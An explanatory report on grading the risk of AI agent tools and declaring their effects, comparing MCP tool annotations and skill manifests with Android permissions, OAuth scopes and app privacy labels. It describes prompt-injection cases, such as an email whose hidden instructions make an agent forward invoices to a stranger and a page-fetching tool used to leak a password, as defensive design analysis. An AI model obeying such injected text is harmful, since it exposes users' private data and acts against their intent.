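Iyer and Babu tested the scheme on 182 tasks with 100 simulated tools. For the attack trials they used a program that follows any injected instruction if the required tool is visible. All the attacks succeeded when every tool was visible, 25% succeeded when a filter showed only the tools needed for the next step and ignored risk, and none succeeded under the full scheme. At λ = 2, all the ordinary tasks still succeeded. At λ = 0.5, half the tasks that required an authorised action failed, because the filter selected the risky shortcut and then kept it hidden.

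Seven language models gave the same result, 25% without the risk gate and 0% with it. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the researchers made the models choose a tool where the service allowed it, and 25% is the share of tasks they had written with a risky shortcut.

When injected text could set the authorisation variables, the success rate of attacks on the full scheme went back up to 25%. This is the most important test for a real deployment. In the benchmark, `read_email` sets the variable `deletion_approved`. Iyer and Babu treat that value as trustworthy because it comes from verified metadata or an explicit user action, not from the message text. A real mail integration would have to maintain that separation inside the same tool that brings in strangers' text.

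Noyan's three tiers control credentials instead of visibility. The scheme covers 15 permissions at a fictional company, each corresponding to a credential or an enforceable restriction. Tier 1 permissions are denied by default, Tier 2 need a justification, and Tier 3 are granted by default. A classifier, separate from the agent, would estimate which permissions the user's request needs. It would have to be very confident to grant a high-risk permission, such as sending external email, but less confident to grant a low-risk one, such as reading the company wiki. The employee's department would limit which permissions the agent could receive.

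Noyan has not yet trained the classifier or tested whether the tiers prevent harm. The study tested only the labeling of which permissions a request needs. The model and the expert agreed very closely on 688 yes-or-no decisions (kappa 0.917), but they disagreed about at least one permission in 20 of the 60 requests. On review, the expert was wrong in ten of these and the model in eight. Deciding whether a request needs a named permission therefore appears much easier than grading the sensitivity of its data, but neither result shows that the permissions are in the right tiers.

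### Grading the three mail tools

The table below grades the mail integration on all five dimensions. The grades apply if the mailbox belongs to a private person, `search_mail` leaves messages unmarked, and `delete_mail` permanently erases one message.

| Dimension | `search_mail` | `send_mail` | `delete_mail` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Medium: exposes private messages | High: can pass secrets to a stranger | Medium: loses one message |
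| Irreversibility | Low: changes nothing in the mailbox | High: no reliable recall | High: no way to restore |
| Data sensitivity | High: returns private correspondence | High: can carry anything the model has read | Low: needs only a message number |
| Reach | Medium: client and model company | High: anyone with an address | Low: the user's mailbox |
| Money or legal commitment | Low | Medium: can make promises | Low |

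These grades are judgements, and the law firm under a court order would raise several in the last column. Combining them into one level requires another judgement. One rule is to take the highest grade on any dimension. Another is to count low as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, and round the average. The table compares these rules with two published rubrics, including the five-level one from *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), which puts access to sensitive data at L3 and irreversible actions at L4.

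| Rule | `search_mail` | `send_mail` | `delete_mail` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grade | High | High | High |
| Rounded average | Medium | High | Medium |
| Iyer and Babu | Low | High | High |
| *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* | L3 | L4 | L4 |

The same tool, `search_mail`, can be graded as low, medium or high risk depending on the rule. Iyer and Babu's rubric covers reversibility, visibility to outsiders and transfer of value, but not the sensitivity of data. A search scores as low risk on all three criteria. Yet a single search can put medical results or a password into the model's input, and from there into a message that the model sends. Once someone else has read them, no tool can undo the disclosure. Noyan, by contrast, treats reading a database as high risk because it creates an opportunity to take data out.

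"Read-only" describes whether a tool can change things, not how risky it is. A read-only tool can't delete files or make unwanted payments, but it may still reveal information to the wrong people or bring in text that contains a prompt injection.

A grading scheme that includes privacy must also rank it against other risks. *Agent Skills* (2026) reports an audit in which a language model assigned each skill one of four levels: safe, privacy risk, moderate risk or critical risk. This order places any privacy risk below any moderate risk of another kind, a ranking that a hospital would probably reject.

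### The case for a single level

There are still good practical reasons to collapse the grades into a single level. A person installing a mail integration won't study a table of five dimensions, and a client must eventually allow a call, ask about it or block it. Iyer and Babu's gate depends only on whether a tool is low-risk. A single level is also easy to audit, since a reviewer can go down a list of tools and challenge any levels that look wrong.

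This shows that somebody needs a level at the moment of decision, but not that the developer should supply it. A client can work out a level from declared effects, but nobody can recover the effects from "medium". Under the rounded average, `search_mail` and `delete_mail` are both medium, but they call for different precautions, such as limiting the search to certain folders for the first and keeping a backup for the second.

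Choosing the higher level when in doubt doesn't solve this either. Iyer and Babu recommend it, arguing that labelling a tool too high only adds an authorisation step. But each step may mean another question for the user, and Shen and colleagues include consent fatigue among their 38 threats. If all three mail tools are "high", the user gets the same warning for finding an invoice as for sending it to a stranger, and may soon stop reading the warnings.

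The better arrangement is for developers to declare a tool's effects and for the client or administrator to turn them into a risk level. Most private users will never write rules for this, so the client's maker would have to provide a sensible default.

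## What did earlier permission systems for apps and extensions show?

Phone and browser platforms required developers to declare what their software needs long before language models could call tools. Some of these declarations are contracts, because the platform blocks any access the developer didn't declare. Others are closer to hints, because the developer fills in a form that doesn't affect how the software runs. The four systems below include both kinds.

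| System | What one entry covers | Who enforces it | When the user decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android permissions | A resource on the phone, such as the contact list | The operating system | Until 2015, at installation; now at first use, for sensitive resources |
| Chrome extension manifests | A website or a browser feature | The browser | At installation, or later for optional permissions |
| OAuth scopes | A group of operations on an online account | The service that holds the account | When connecting the account |
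| App-store privacy labels | A type of data and the purpose of collecting it | Nobody while the app runs, though the store may review the form | Before installation, if the user reads the label |

### What the declarations look like

Suppose the developer of the mail integration had built it as an Android app instead. Its manifest would have one line for each permission. This one requests the contact list, so that the app can complete addresses:

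```xml
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.READ_CONTACTS" />
```

Android 2.2, released in 2010, had 134 permissions at three levels. An app needed a "normal" permission to change the wallpaper and a "dangerous" one to read contacts or send text messages. In practice, only software that came with the phone could get the most powerful permissions, such as the one for deleting other apps.

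Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, traced how Android enforces most of these permissions. A library inside the app passes the app's request to a separate system process, which checks the permission before carrying out the request. A check in the library alone would not work, because the app could skip the library and contact the system process directly.

As a Chrome extension for a webmail site, the mail integration might have this manifest:

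```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Mail helper",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": ["storage"],
  "host_permissions": ["*://mail.example.com/*"]
}
```

The last line lists the websites whose pages the extension can read and change. A developer could instead write `<all_urls>`, which covers every site, and Chrome would warn the user about this at installation. A narrower option, `activeTab`, gives access only to the page where the user clicks the extension's button, and only until the user leaves that site.

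Manifest V3, the current version of the format, lists the websites an extension asks to access separately from its other permissions. It also bars extensions from running code that they download after installation, so that Google's reviewers can see all the code an extension runs. Under the previous version, an ad blocker read each network request and decided whether to stop it. Now it gives the browser a list of rules and the browser does the blocking, so a simple ad blocker no longer needs to see the user's traffic. Google made a broad permission unnecessary by redesigning the interface, which is better than asking users to judge whether to grant it.

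OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one service access to an account at another without handing over the password. The mail integration would ask Google for certain scopes, Google would show them to the user, and after approval it would issue a token (a temporary credential) that works only for those operations. For searching and sending, the request might contain this, with Google's long scope names shortened:

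```text
scope = gmail.readonly gmail.send
```

Google checks the scopes at every call, and the scopes distinguish between two kinds of deletion. A `delete_mail` tool that moves messages to the bin can work with `gmail.modify`, but one that permanently erases them needs the scope for full access to the mailbox. No scope covers deletion alone, and both of these scopes also allow reading and sending. The three mail tools would normally share one token, so Google couldn't confine `search_mail` to reading if the token also covered deletion.

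Privacy labels describe what happens to data. According to Lin, Juneja and colleagues (2024), in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy*, Apple made them mandatory in December 2020 and Google in July 2022. Google's version is called the Data safety section, and Khedkar, Schlichtig and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, describe the form behind it. For each type of data, the developer answers a few closed questions. A mail app's answers might be these:

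```text
Data type:               Messages > Emails
Collected:               yes
Shared:                  no
Processed ephemerally:   no
Collection optional:     no
Purpose:                 app functionality
```

Apple has a similar label for users. Since May 2024, it has also required a privacy manifest, a machine-readable file that ships with the app and helps the App Store check the developer's disclosures.

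### Why developers ask for too much

An enforced permission limits what an app can do, but the limit is only useful if the app's permissions are close to what it needs. Felt and Chin's team checked whether they were in Android apps downloaded in October 2010. Android's documentation gave the permission requirements of only 78 methods (the functions that apps call to use the phone), so the researchers modified Android to log its permission checks and ran automated tests, which revealed requirements for 1,259. They built a tool, Stowaway, that finds the calls in an app's compiled code, works out the largest set of permissions those calls could need, and compares it with the permissions listed in the app's manifest.

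Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (35.8%) as requesting at least one permission that their code didn't need. The researchers checked its results by hand on another 40 apps and found that 3 of the 42 flagged permissions were false alarms. Allowing for such errors, they estimated the true rate at about 30% for the apps whose code Stowaway could fully analyse. Of the apps flagged in that group, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

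Many of the unnecessary permission requests seem to have come from confusion. Some developers requested permissions with names that sounded relevant. Others asked for permission to do something that another app did for them. For example, 81% of the apps that needlessly requested camera permission opened the phone's own camera app, which already had it. Developers also copied bad advice from message boards and left in permissions that they had needed only for testing.

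Android also gave developers a reason to request permissions they might only need later, because it did not automatically install an update that requested more permissions than the previous version. Felt and colleagues suggested that developers might do this but did not measure how many did. Chrome creates a similar incentive. If an update triggers a new permission warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Requesting `<all_urls>` from the start avoids this and saves the developer the work of listing sites. The Android figures don't measure how many extension developers request `<all_urls>` for these reasons.

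AI tool manifests would involve the same trade-off. If every newly declared effect needs fresh approval, developers have a reason to declare effects they don't yet use. But without fresh approval, an update could let `search_mail` send messages without users knowing.

Stowaway compared the permissions an app requests with those its code uses, so it could not detect a permission that the code uses but the user would consider unnecessary. For example, it would not flag a game that reads the player's location for advertising. It would also not flag an internet radio app that contacts a single server, although Android's `INTERNET` permission covers every address. The radio app's developer has no narrower permission to request, so some excess access results from how the platform's designers defined the permissions.

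### Who reads a permission screen?

In 2011, Android's store listed an app's permissions on the last page of the installation process, where the user could accept all of them or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied whether this worked, using an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25.

In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, the researchers asked people to install a coupon app and describe what they were doing, without revealing that the study was about security. Of the 24 people whose attention they could assess, four looked at the permissions, ten knew that the page existed but didn't look, and ten didn't know that it listed permissions. Four people is a small number, but their share of the group, 17%, is close to the survey's. This is reassuring because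 people tend to overstate their caution in surveys and had less chance to do so in the laboratory.

Few users understood the permissions either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. However, an answer counted as wrong if it missed any correct option, and just over half of all answers included at least one correct option. Some of the mistakes would still matter in practice. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35% knew it could place calls.

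Three of the ten people who skipped the permissions said they used to read them but had stopped. One of the three had worried about location access until she noticed how many of her apps requested it. About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning at the time. Three accounts are too few to prove that repetition caused the loss of attention, but they fit the consent fatigue that Shen and colleagues list among threats to MCP.

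The screens were still useful to a minority. Five of the 25 laboratory participants could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Six had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles, and 22 read reviews while choosing the coupon app. A few careful readers can therefore protect many others if they can pass on what they find. For AI tools, a registry's reviewer or an administrator who approves a connector for a whole company is well placed to do this, so a manifest may be worth writing well even if most users never open it.

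### From installation to first use

Android 6.0, released in 2015, began requiring apps to request sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, while running. An app still lists its permissions in the manifest, but the user can refuse one of these requests, keep the app, and change the decision later in the settings.

Run-time prompts removed the all-or-nothing choice. They also gave people some context, since a request for the camera makes more sense just after someone taps "take photo" than on an installation page. They did less to help people understand what the permissions covered. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris et al., 2024) cites a study of run-time prompts in which most users couldn't work out which resources and actions each group of permissions included.

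*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) had argued, from data collected before the change, that a single prompt at first use is also not enough. The researchers gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that logged every use of a permission, and the participants used them as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests. About 75% came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off.

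Most of these requests were harmless, such as checks on whether the phone was online. But the phones displayed the GPS icon for only 0.04% of requests for location data, because apps mostly used other sources, such as nearby Wi-Fi networks. Someone who lets an app use their location to show a map may not know that the app keeps using it overnight.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of moments when an app had used a sensitive permission, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. In about half of the unwanted cases, they thought the request was unrelated to the app's purpose. People would probably block fewer requests on their own phones, since blocking had no consequences in the interview but might break a real app. The answers still show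 that people judge a request by its circumstances as well as by the type of data.

Asking users for permission every time is impractical. Wijesekera and colleagues found about 213 requests per hour for each user, even when they counted only those that actually exposed location, text messages or browsing history. One alternative is to ask again only when circumstances have changed. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) describes a machine-learning model for this purpose. If a user has allowed an app to read some data in one situation, the system wouldn't ask again in similar ones. The most useful clues were which app was in the foreground and whether the requesting app was visible. Android later adopted simpler measures of the same kind, letting users allow location access only while an app is in use or grant a permission just once.

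Android now grants the `INTERNET` permission automatically, so an app that has permission to read the contact list can send it anywhere without another prompt. The operating system controls whether an app gets the data but has little control over what the developer does with it afterwards. Privacy labels are meant to cover that later use.

### How accurate are labels that nobody enforces?

Google Play generates each app's list of permissions automatically from the app's manifest, but it bases the Data safety section on the developer's own answers.

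Arkalakis and colleagues ran almost 5,000 Android apps and compared their behaviour with those answers. Their system tapped through each app automatically, logged calls to functions that return personal or device data, and examined the network traffic. It accepted consent requests in some runs and refused them in others. The Data safety sections of 81% of the apps omitted at least one practice. Of all the apps, 69.2% did not fully disclose what data they collected, and 43.1% did not fully disclose what they shared.

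The 81% partly reflects a strict definition of a discrepancy. Google doesn't require developers to declare data that an app processes only on the phone, or data that a server processes only briefly. It also exempts transfers the user has agreed to and some transfers to service providers. Arkalakis and colleagues consider these exemptions loopholes and counted any undeclared access as a discrepancy, so some of the apps may have followed Google's rules. The exemptions are less likely to account for the lower figure for sharing, which is based on data that left the phone.

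Apple's labels have similar problems. Ali, Balash and colleagues (2023) point out in *Honesty is the Best Policy* that Apple does not validate them. In the most recent audit, *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) tested apps for the Vision Pro headset. Apple offers no way to control the headset by program, so they built a device that imitates a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard and used it to explore 324 apps for 20 minutes each. They recorded the network traffic and compared it with each app's privacy policy, label and privacy manifest. They found at least one violation in 188 apps (58%), and more than 60% of the data flows lacked proper disclosure. In a trial on 50 apps, the automatic method had found 151 of the 157 violations that people found by hand.

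Of these precedents, Apple's privacy manifest is the most like an AI tool's declaration of its own effects, because it is machine-readable, mandatory and written by the developer. A fixed format makes a declaration easier to check, but Xiong and colleagues found that the manifests were often incomplete or misdescribed the actual data flows.

Many audits compare a label only with the app's privacy policy, which is weaker evidence because the developer is responsible for both. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) found discrepancies between the two in nearly 53% of 7,770 popular Android games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. A discrepancy doesn't show which document is wrong. It may be the policy, since 64.9% of the games shared a policy with another game, and a generic policy may list data that a particular game never accesses. The researchers also searched the games' code for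 possible requests for sensitive data. The policies covered 66.8% of these requests, and the Data safety sections only 36.4%. Some of this code may never run, but that applies equally to both documents, so the labels seem less complete than the policies.

Android developers tended to request too many permissions, while developers filling in labels tended to leave things out. Enforcement probably explains much of this difference. If a developer forgets to request access to the contact list, the app fails as soon as it is tested, but an extra permission causes no visible fault. Leaving something off a label doesn't affect how the app runs, and a shorter list may look better to customers. An AI tool's declared effects are like a label if nobody enforces them, so missing effects are a bigger concern for clients than superfluous ones.

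Many of the omissions may be honest mistakes. Khedkar and colleagues surveyed 41 Android developers and analysed 172 online discussions about the Data safety form. Developers were generally confident that they knew what data their apps collected, but less confident about translating it into Google's categories. Fifteen of the 41 said they did not categorise the data at all, in several cases because they believed their app collected none. The survey was small and its participants were volunteers, so the exact share means little, but Stein's volunteers had a similar difficulty when they tried to label how general a tool was.

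Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of the discrepancies to third-party libraries, such as advertising libraries, and 41% to the developers' own code. The developer of a mail integration that uses someone else's package to read attachments could likewise overlook what that package does.

### Where the comparison with AI tools breaks down

Android can enforce permissions because apps must go through the operating system to reach the phone's resources. Software on the user's computer can similarly restrict an AI tool that runs there. But many tools run on the integration developer's server. When the model calls `search_mail`, the client can inspect the query and the messages returned, but it can't detect whether the server also stores the messages or passes them to an advertiser.

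Phones have the same limit once data leaves the device, which is why they need privacy labels as well as permissions. For a remote tool, the limit applies to nearly everything it does. The main exception is a tool that acts on an account at another service, because that service can enforce scopes. Google can stop the mail integration from deleting messages, regardless of its manifest, but not from keeping copies of messages it was allowed to read. For declarations about such copies, the record of privacy labels is a better guide to accuracy than the record of Android permissions.

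Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that Android checks permissions the same way for every app, whereas each MCP server has its own authorisation rules. Some servers check nothing. Many request authorisation once and reuse it for every later call, whoever makes it. Fewer tie it to the particular caller. The service behind the server, such as a mail provider, receives only the server's identity, so it can't identify which agent started the request.

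An analysis of 6,137 MCP servers found that 46.4% had missing authorisation, or cached or reused it in ways the researchers judged insecure. Reusing an authorisation is a serious risk if strangers can reach the server over the network, because they could then act with the permissions that the original user granted. It matters little if the server runs on one person's laptop and only one client can reach it.

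The list of resources is also less stable for MCP tools than for Android apps. Android apps could only request permissions from a list written by Android's designers. MCP developers invent their own operations, from editing a spreadsheet to moving a robot arm, so no platform owner can write a complete list in advance. A standard could still list broad effects, such as sending data to a third party, but a developer may then have to declare something much broader than what the tool does, as with the radio app.

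The largest difference is that a model decides how an agent uses its permissions, whereas on a phone the developer's code determines what an app does with them, usually in response to the user's taps or a schedule. A prompt injection can therefore make an agent use an approved `send_mail` for a purpose the user never intended. A skill's text can also steer the agent before it calls any tool. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adapting Android-style permissions.

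On phones, whether an app is visible on the screen helps indicate whether the user expects it to act. Visibility is a much weaker clue for agents, because an agent may work in the background for an hour on a task the user requested. What the model has read since the user last approved something is probably a more useful clue for a client.

AI clients have one advantage over Android's permission prompts, which is that a client has access to the arguments of each tool call before it runs. When an Android app requests the contact list, the prompt can't show which contacts the app will use or where it will send them. An AI client can display a specific question, such as "Send this invoice to an address you have never written to?", which people can answer without knowing what a permission is. The number of questions would still have to stay low, because an agent that makes dozens of calls in one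 task could cause the same fatigue that Android users described in 2011.

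## What do today's AI tool manifests declare?

Developers of AI tools have to describe how to call each tool, because a model can't use it otherwise. They can usually leave out what a call changes and what happens to the data. The table below sorts the main fields of five manifest formats by the kind of information they hold.

OpenAI has retired its 2023 format for ChatGPT plugins, but the format is a useful baseline. It consisted of a short manifest and an OpenAPI file, which is a standard description of a web service's operations. Microsoft's manifest for Microsoft 365 Copilot plugins keeps several of the same field names. The table has two MCP formats because a tool definition describes a single tool and a registry entry describes a whole server. Skill frontmatter is the block of fields at the top of a skill's main file.

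| | ChatGPT plugin (2023) | MCP tool definition | MCP registry entry | Skill frontmatter | Microsoft 365 Copilot plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | `name_for_human`, `contact_email`, `legal_info_url` | `name`, `title`, `icons` | `name`, `version`, `repository` | `name`, `license` | `name_for_human`, `contact_email`, `legal_info_url` |
| Interface | `description_for_model`, OpenAPI file | `description`, `inputSchema`, `outputSchema` | `packages`, `remotes` (how to start or reach the server) | `description`, `compatibility` | `functions`, `runtimes` |
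| Authentication | `auth` | Missing | Secrets that the server needs | Missing | `auth` |
| Permissions | OAuth `scope`, inside `auth` | Missing | Missing | `allowed-tools`, in part | Missing |
| Effects | Missing, apart from the HTTP method | `annotations` | Missing | Missing | `confirmation`, `data_handling` |
| Data handling | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | `data_handling`, `privacy_policy_url` |

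Some of these gaps are harmless. For example, MCP handles authentication when the client contacts the server, so individual tool definitions don't need a field for it.

The interface fields are the most complete, and probably the most accurate, because mistakes in them tend to show up in use. If the schema for `delete_mail` names the wrong argument, the call fails the first time anyone tries it. The Model Context Protocol specification also requires servers to validate the arguments they receive and, if a developer declares an output schema, to return structured results that conform to it. Nothing similar corrects the fields that describe a tool's effects. If a developer wrongly marks `delete_mail` as read-only, it will still work perfectly in every test. Android permissions and privacy labels differ in the same way.

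A tool's declared identity is weaker than the table suggests. Its name only has to be unique within its server, so two integrations can each offer a `send_mail`. According to the specification, clients should not rely on the server's name to tell them apart either. A tool definition doesn't identify the publisher, but the registry entry's name is tied to a web domain or GitHub account that the publisher controls.

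But the registry entry doesn't list the server's tools, which a client sees only after contacting the server. Someone comparing two mail integrations in the registry can see where the code is, which version is current and which passwords or keys each one needs, but not that only one of them can delete messages. A proposed "server card", a file at a fixed web address, might help. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap post of August 2026, the card is meant to let clients discover and reason about a server without connecting to it. A working group was still settling the conventions at that point. If the card ends up listing tools and their annotations, an administrator could review a server before anyone in the organisation connects to it.

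### Where data handling goes when it has no field

Developers can put facts about data into the free-text description, and the MCP specification recommends this in one case. If a tool creates something that the server stores between calls, such as a shopping basket, the developer should state the server's retention policy in the tool's description, for instance that baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity. This lets the model see the policy before it creates the basket. But a client can't easily block every tool that keeps data for more than a day if each developer words the policy differently.

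Two MCP fields can be mistaken for privacy labels. Since July 2026, a server's list of tools has carried a `cacheScope` of "public" or "private", which controls whether shared intermediaries may store a copy of the list. It doesn't indicate whether the tools handle private data. Tool results can also carry "annotations", which are separate from the annotations on the tools themselves and record a piece of content's intended audience, its priority and when it last changed.

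Microsoft's format shows that a field for data handling is feasible. For each function, a developer can list how it handles data by choosing one or more of five values. `search_mail` would be `GetPrivateData`, `send_mail` would be `DataExport`, and `delete_mail` would be `ResourceStateUpdate`. The other two values are `GetPublicData` and `DataTransform`. Developers know which values apply to their functions. The values don't cover what the developer's server keeps afterwards, for which the format only has a link to a privacy policy.

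### What `allowed-tools` allows

The only field for permissions in a skill's frontmatter is easy to misread. Suppose someone writes a skill for forwarding invoices, with this at the top (the tool names are simplified):

```yaml
---
name: forward-invoices
description: Finds an invoice in the mailbox and forwards it to the accountant
allowed-tools: search_mail send_mail
---
```

The `allowed-tools` field lists pre-approved tools, which the client may run without asking while the skill is in use. The list here includes search and send but not delete, yet an agent following the skill can still call `delete_mail` if the user has installed it. The client's ordinary rules then apply, so the user usually gets a confirmation prompt.

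Leaving a tool off the list therefore doesn't make it unavailable, and a skill with no `allowed-tools` field may use every tool the agent has. A longer list means fewer prompts. In the invoice attack, where an email contains hidden instructions to forward invoices to a stranger, this skill would let the assistant call `send_mail` without the prompt that might have stopped the attack. If the list includes a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the skill's author has in effect asked for pre-approval of anything those commands can do.

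In the terms used for phones, the field is the skill author's request for permission. A reviewer can learn from it which safeguards the author would like to skip, but has to read the instructions and scripts to learn what the skill does. The Agent Skills format marks the field as experimental, and support varies between clients.

Skills and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are becoming more closely connected. MCP's index of proposals now lists a Skills Extension as final, and MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* notes that skill metadata may interact with tool annotations.

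### MCP's four hints

The MCP tool definition is the most widely used of these formats. Its `annotations`, added in March 2025, are the closest thing to a common vocabulary for describing a tool's effects. Four of the five annotations are yes-or-no hints about the tool's behaviour, and the fifth, `title`, is a display name that a separate field on the tool has since replaced. The definitions and defaults below come from the Model Context Protocol schema, and the last column comes from the maintainers' March 2026 post.

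| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | If true, skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things; if false, it only adds | true | If true, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | If true, retry after a failure |
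| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of external entities | true | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

The second and third hints apply only if the tool is not read-only. The schema illustrates the fourth with web search as an open-world tool and memory as a closed-world one.

All the defaults are cautious. If the developer of the mail integration sets no annotations, a client should assume that `search_mail` may change or destroy data, have further effects if called again, and interact with outside parties. Honest developers then have a reason to fill in the fields, because leaving them blank would trigger needless prompts, but only if clients apply the defaults. Clients vary in how strictly they do so, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers' post.

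With every hint that applies written out, the three mail tools might look like this:

```json
{
  "search_mail": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": true
  },
  "send_mail": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  },
  "delete_mail": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
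    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

Each block would go under `annotations` in that tool's entry. Several of the values are judgement calls. `search_mail` is read-only if it doesn't mark messages as read. Whether its world is open is debatable, because it only touches one account but anyone who has the address can send messages there. The maintainers advise treating whatever a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content, which favours marking it open (`true`). They also note that "external" can mean outside a company's network or outside one computer, depending on where the server runs.

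`delete_mail` counts as idempotent because deleting the same message twice has no more effect than deleting it once, but `send_mail` doesn't, because a second call sends a second email. This hint has become more useful since July 2026 because the new specification removed the way to resume an interrupted response, so a client that loses the connection has to repeat the request. If the first `send_mail` call had already gone through, the accountant gets the invoice twice.

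The value most likely to surprise a user is `destructiveHint: false` on `send_mail`. It is correct because sending adds a message and overwrites nothing. But a client that follows the table's last column would show a special warning before deleting a newsletter and only an ordinary confirmation before emailing the user's tax return to a stranger.

### What the hints can't tell apart

If a tool is read-only, the only other meaningful hint is `openWorldHint`, which gives two possible descriptions. Other tools have three meaningful hints, which give eight. The four hints can therefore describe ten kinds of tool, and some very different tools get the same description.

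`search_mail` has the same hints as a web search, read-only and open-world, because no hint distinguishes private correspondence from public pages. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would let the model read the whole mailbox without asking the user. A tool that reads medical records from a hospital's internal database would look even safer, because it is read-only and closed-world, the most reassuring combination of hints.

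`openWorldHint` also combines two risks that call for different precautions. `search_mail` and `send_mail` both have `openWorldHint: true`. `search_mail` brings in text that strangers wrote, so the client should check the model's next actions more carefully. `send_mail` passes the user's data to other people, so the client should check the message before it is sent. The client can guess from `readOnlyHint` which of these two tools sends data, but that guess fails for other tools. A tool that fetches web pages is read-only, but an attacker can still use it to leak a password by having the model put it in the address of the page it requests.

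A client can't act on the two dangers separately unless it can determine which of them a tool presents. The merged hint still has some merit, because many tools that reach outside present both dangers, as the page-fetching tool shows, and a developer who had to answer two questions might overlook the less obvious danger.

The hints also leave out most of the dimensions researchers use to grade effects. `destructiveHint` doesn't distinguish a tool that permanently erases a message from one that overwrites a draft but keeps the old version. No hint covers money, so a bank transfer tool, which adds a transaction and deletes nothing, could have the same hints as `send_mail`.

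Some software makers have adapted MCP's vocabulary. Databricks' *Interface* for tool annotations deprecates the separate read-only and destructive flags in favour of a single `effect` label. Users must approve calls labelled as writes, updates or destructive actions, and the label also determines what the approval card looks like. Using one label avoids contradictions such as a tool marked both read-only and destructive. Databricks keeps the old flags so that its tools still work with software that expects MCP's version.

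Developers can also add their own fields to an MCP tool through the `_meta` section of its definition, which accepts keys prefixed with an organisation's name. For example, a hospital could write `com.example/patient-data` on its tools and program its own client to look for that key. Other clients would ignore it, so this suits an organisation that runs both the server and the client but can't set a shared vocabulary for everyone else.

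### The dispute over hints from untrusted servers

MCP does not prevent a developer from setting the annotation `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool that deletes files. While the annotations were under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, who had drafted the annotations, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

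As a compromise, the project made annotations hints that are untrusted by default, and each client determines how much weight to give them based on its information about the server. The schema's wording is close to Hosmer's position: clients should never make decisions about tool use based on annotations from untrusted servers. In a later post, the maintainers are slightly less strict and treat such annotations as "informational".

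The defaults make Spahr-Summers's objection stronger than it first appears. Changing a hint from its default always makes the tool sound safer, by claiming that it only reads, only adds, can safely repeat a call, or deals with a closed world. A client that applies the defaults already assumes the worst about every tool, so a hint can only make it less careful. The client should disregard such claims from a server it doesn't trust, so it learns nothing from that server's hints.

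Few clients can warn about every unannotated tool without tiring their users. For a client that doesn't fully apply the defaults, an explicit `destructiveHint: true` is useful even from an unknown developer, because a dishonest developer has little to gain by making a tool look more dangerous than it is. A sensible rule would be to trust any server's hint that a tool is dangerous, but to trust hints that a tool is safe only when they come from trusted servers.

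The annotations don't help with deciding which servers to trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can reasonably base its policy on the hints, but a person who installed a mail integration found through a web search has much less evidence for judging whether to trust its server.

### Hint or contract

The maintainers now use the distinction between hints and contracts to judge proposals for new annotations. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they treat it as a request for a contract, which belongs in the authorisation system or in the software that runs the tool. A good hint is useful even if some servers get it wrong.

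By that standard, `readOnlyHint` is an awkward case. Its main use is to let a client skip the confirmation prompt, which is safe only if the hint is true. The maintainers acknowledge that a client can't act on it when it comes from an untrusted server. `idempotentHint` has a similar problem, although a mistake usually does less harm. `openWorldHint: true` meets the standard more easily, because a client that checks a tool's output unnecessarily loses only a little time.

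A contract can also support a hint, as when Google issues the mail integration a token that only allows reading. The MCP tool definition has no field for such a limit, so a client can't tell whether a hint is supported.

Clients have made modest use of the hints so far, most often to decide when to ask for confirmation. As of March 2026, the maintainers knew of no MCP client that let users filter tools by their annotations or showed the annotations in approval prompts. The closest feature in production was a read-only mode for GitHub's tools, which about 17% of users had turned on. A user asked to approve `delete_mail` would thus see the tool's name and perhaps its arguments, but not the developer's declaration that the call is destructive.

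### Proposals for more annotations

Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). The broadest one on this subject is SEP-1984, "Comprehensive Tool Annotations for Governance/UX". As the title indicates, it would expand the small set of hints into a fuller vocabulary for organisations that need to set rules for tools and applications that need to explain them to users. Companies deploying agents across a workforce have been asking for this.

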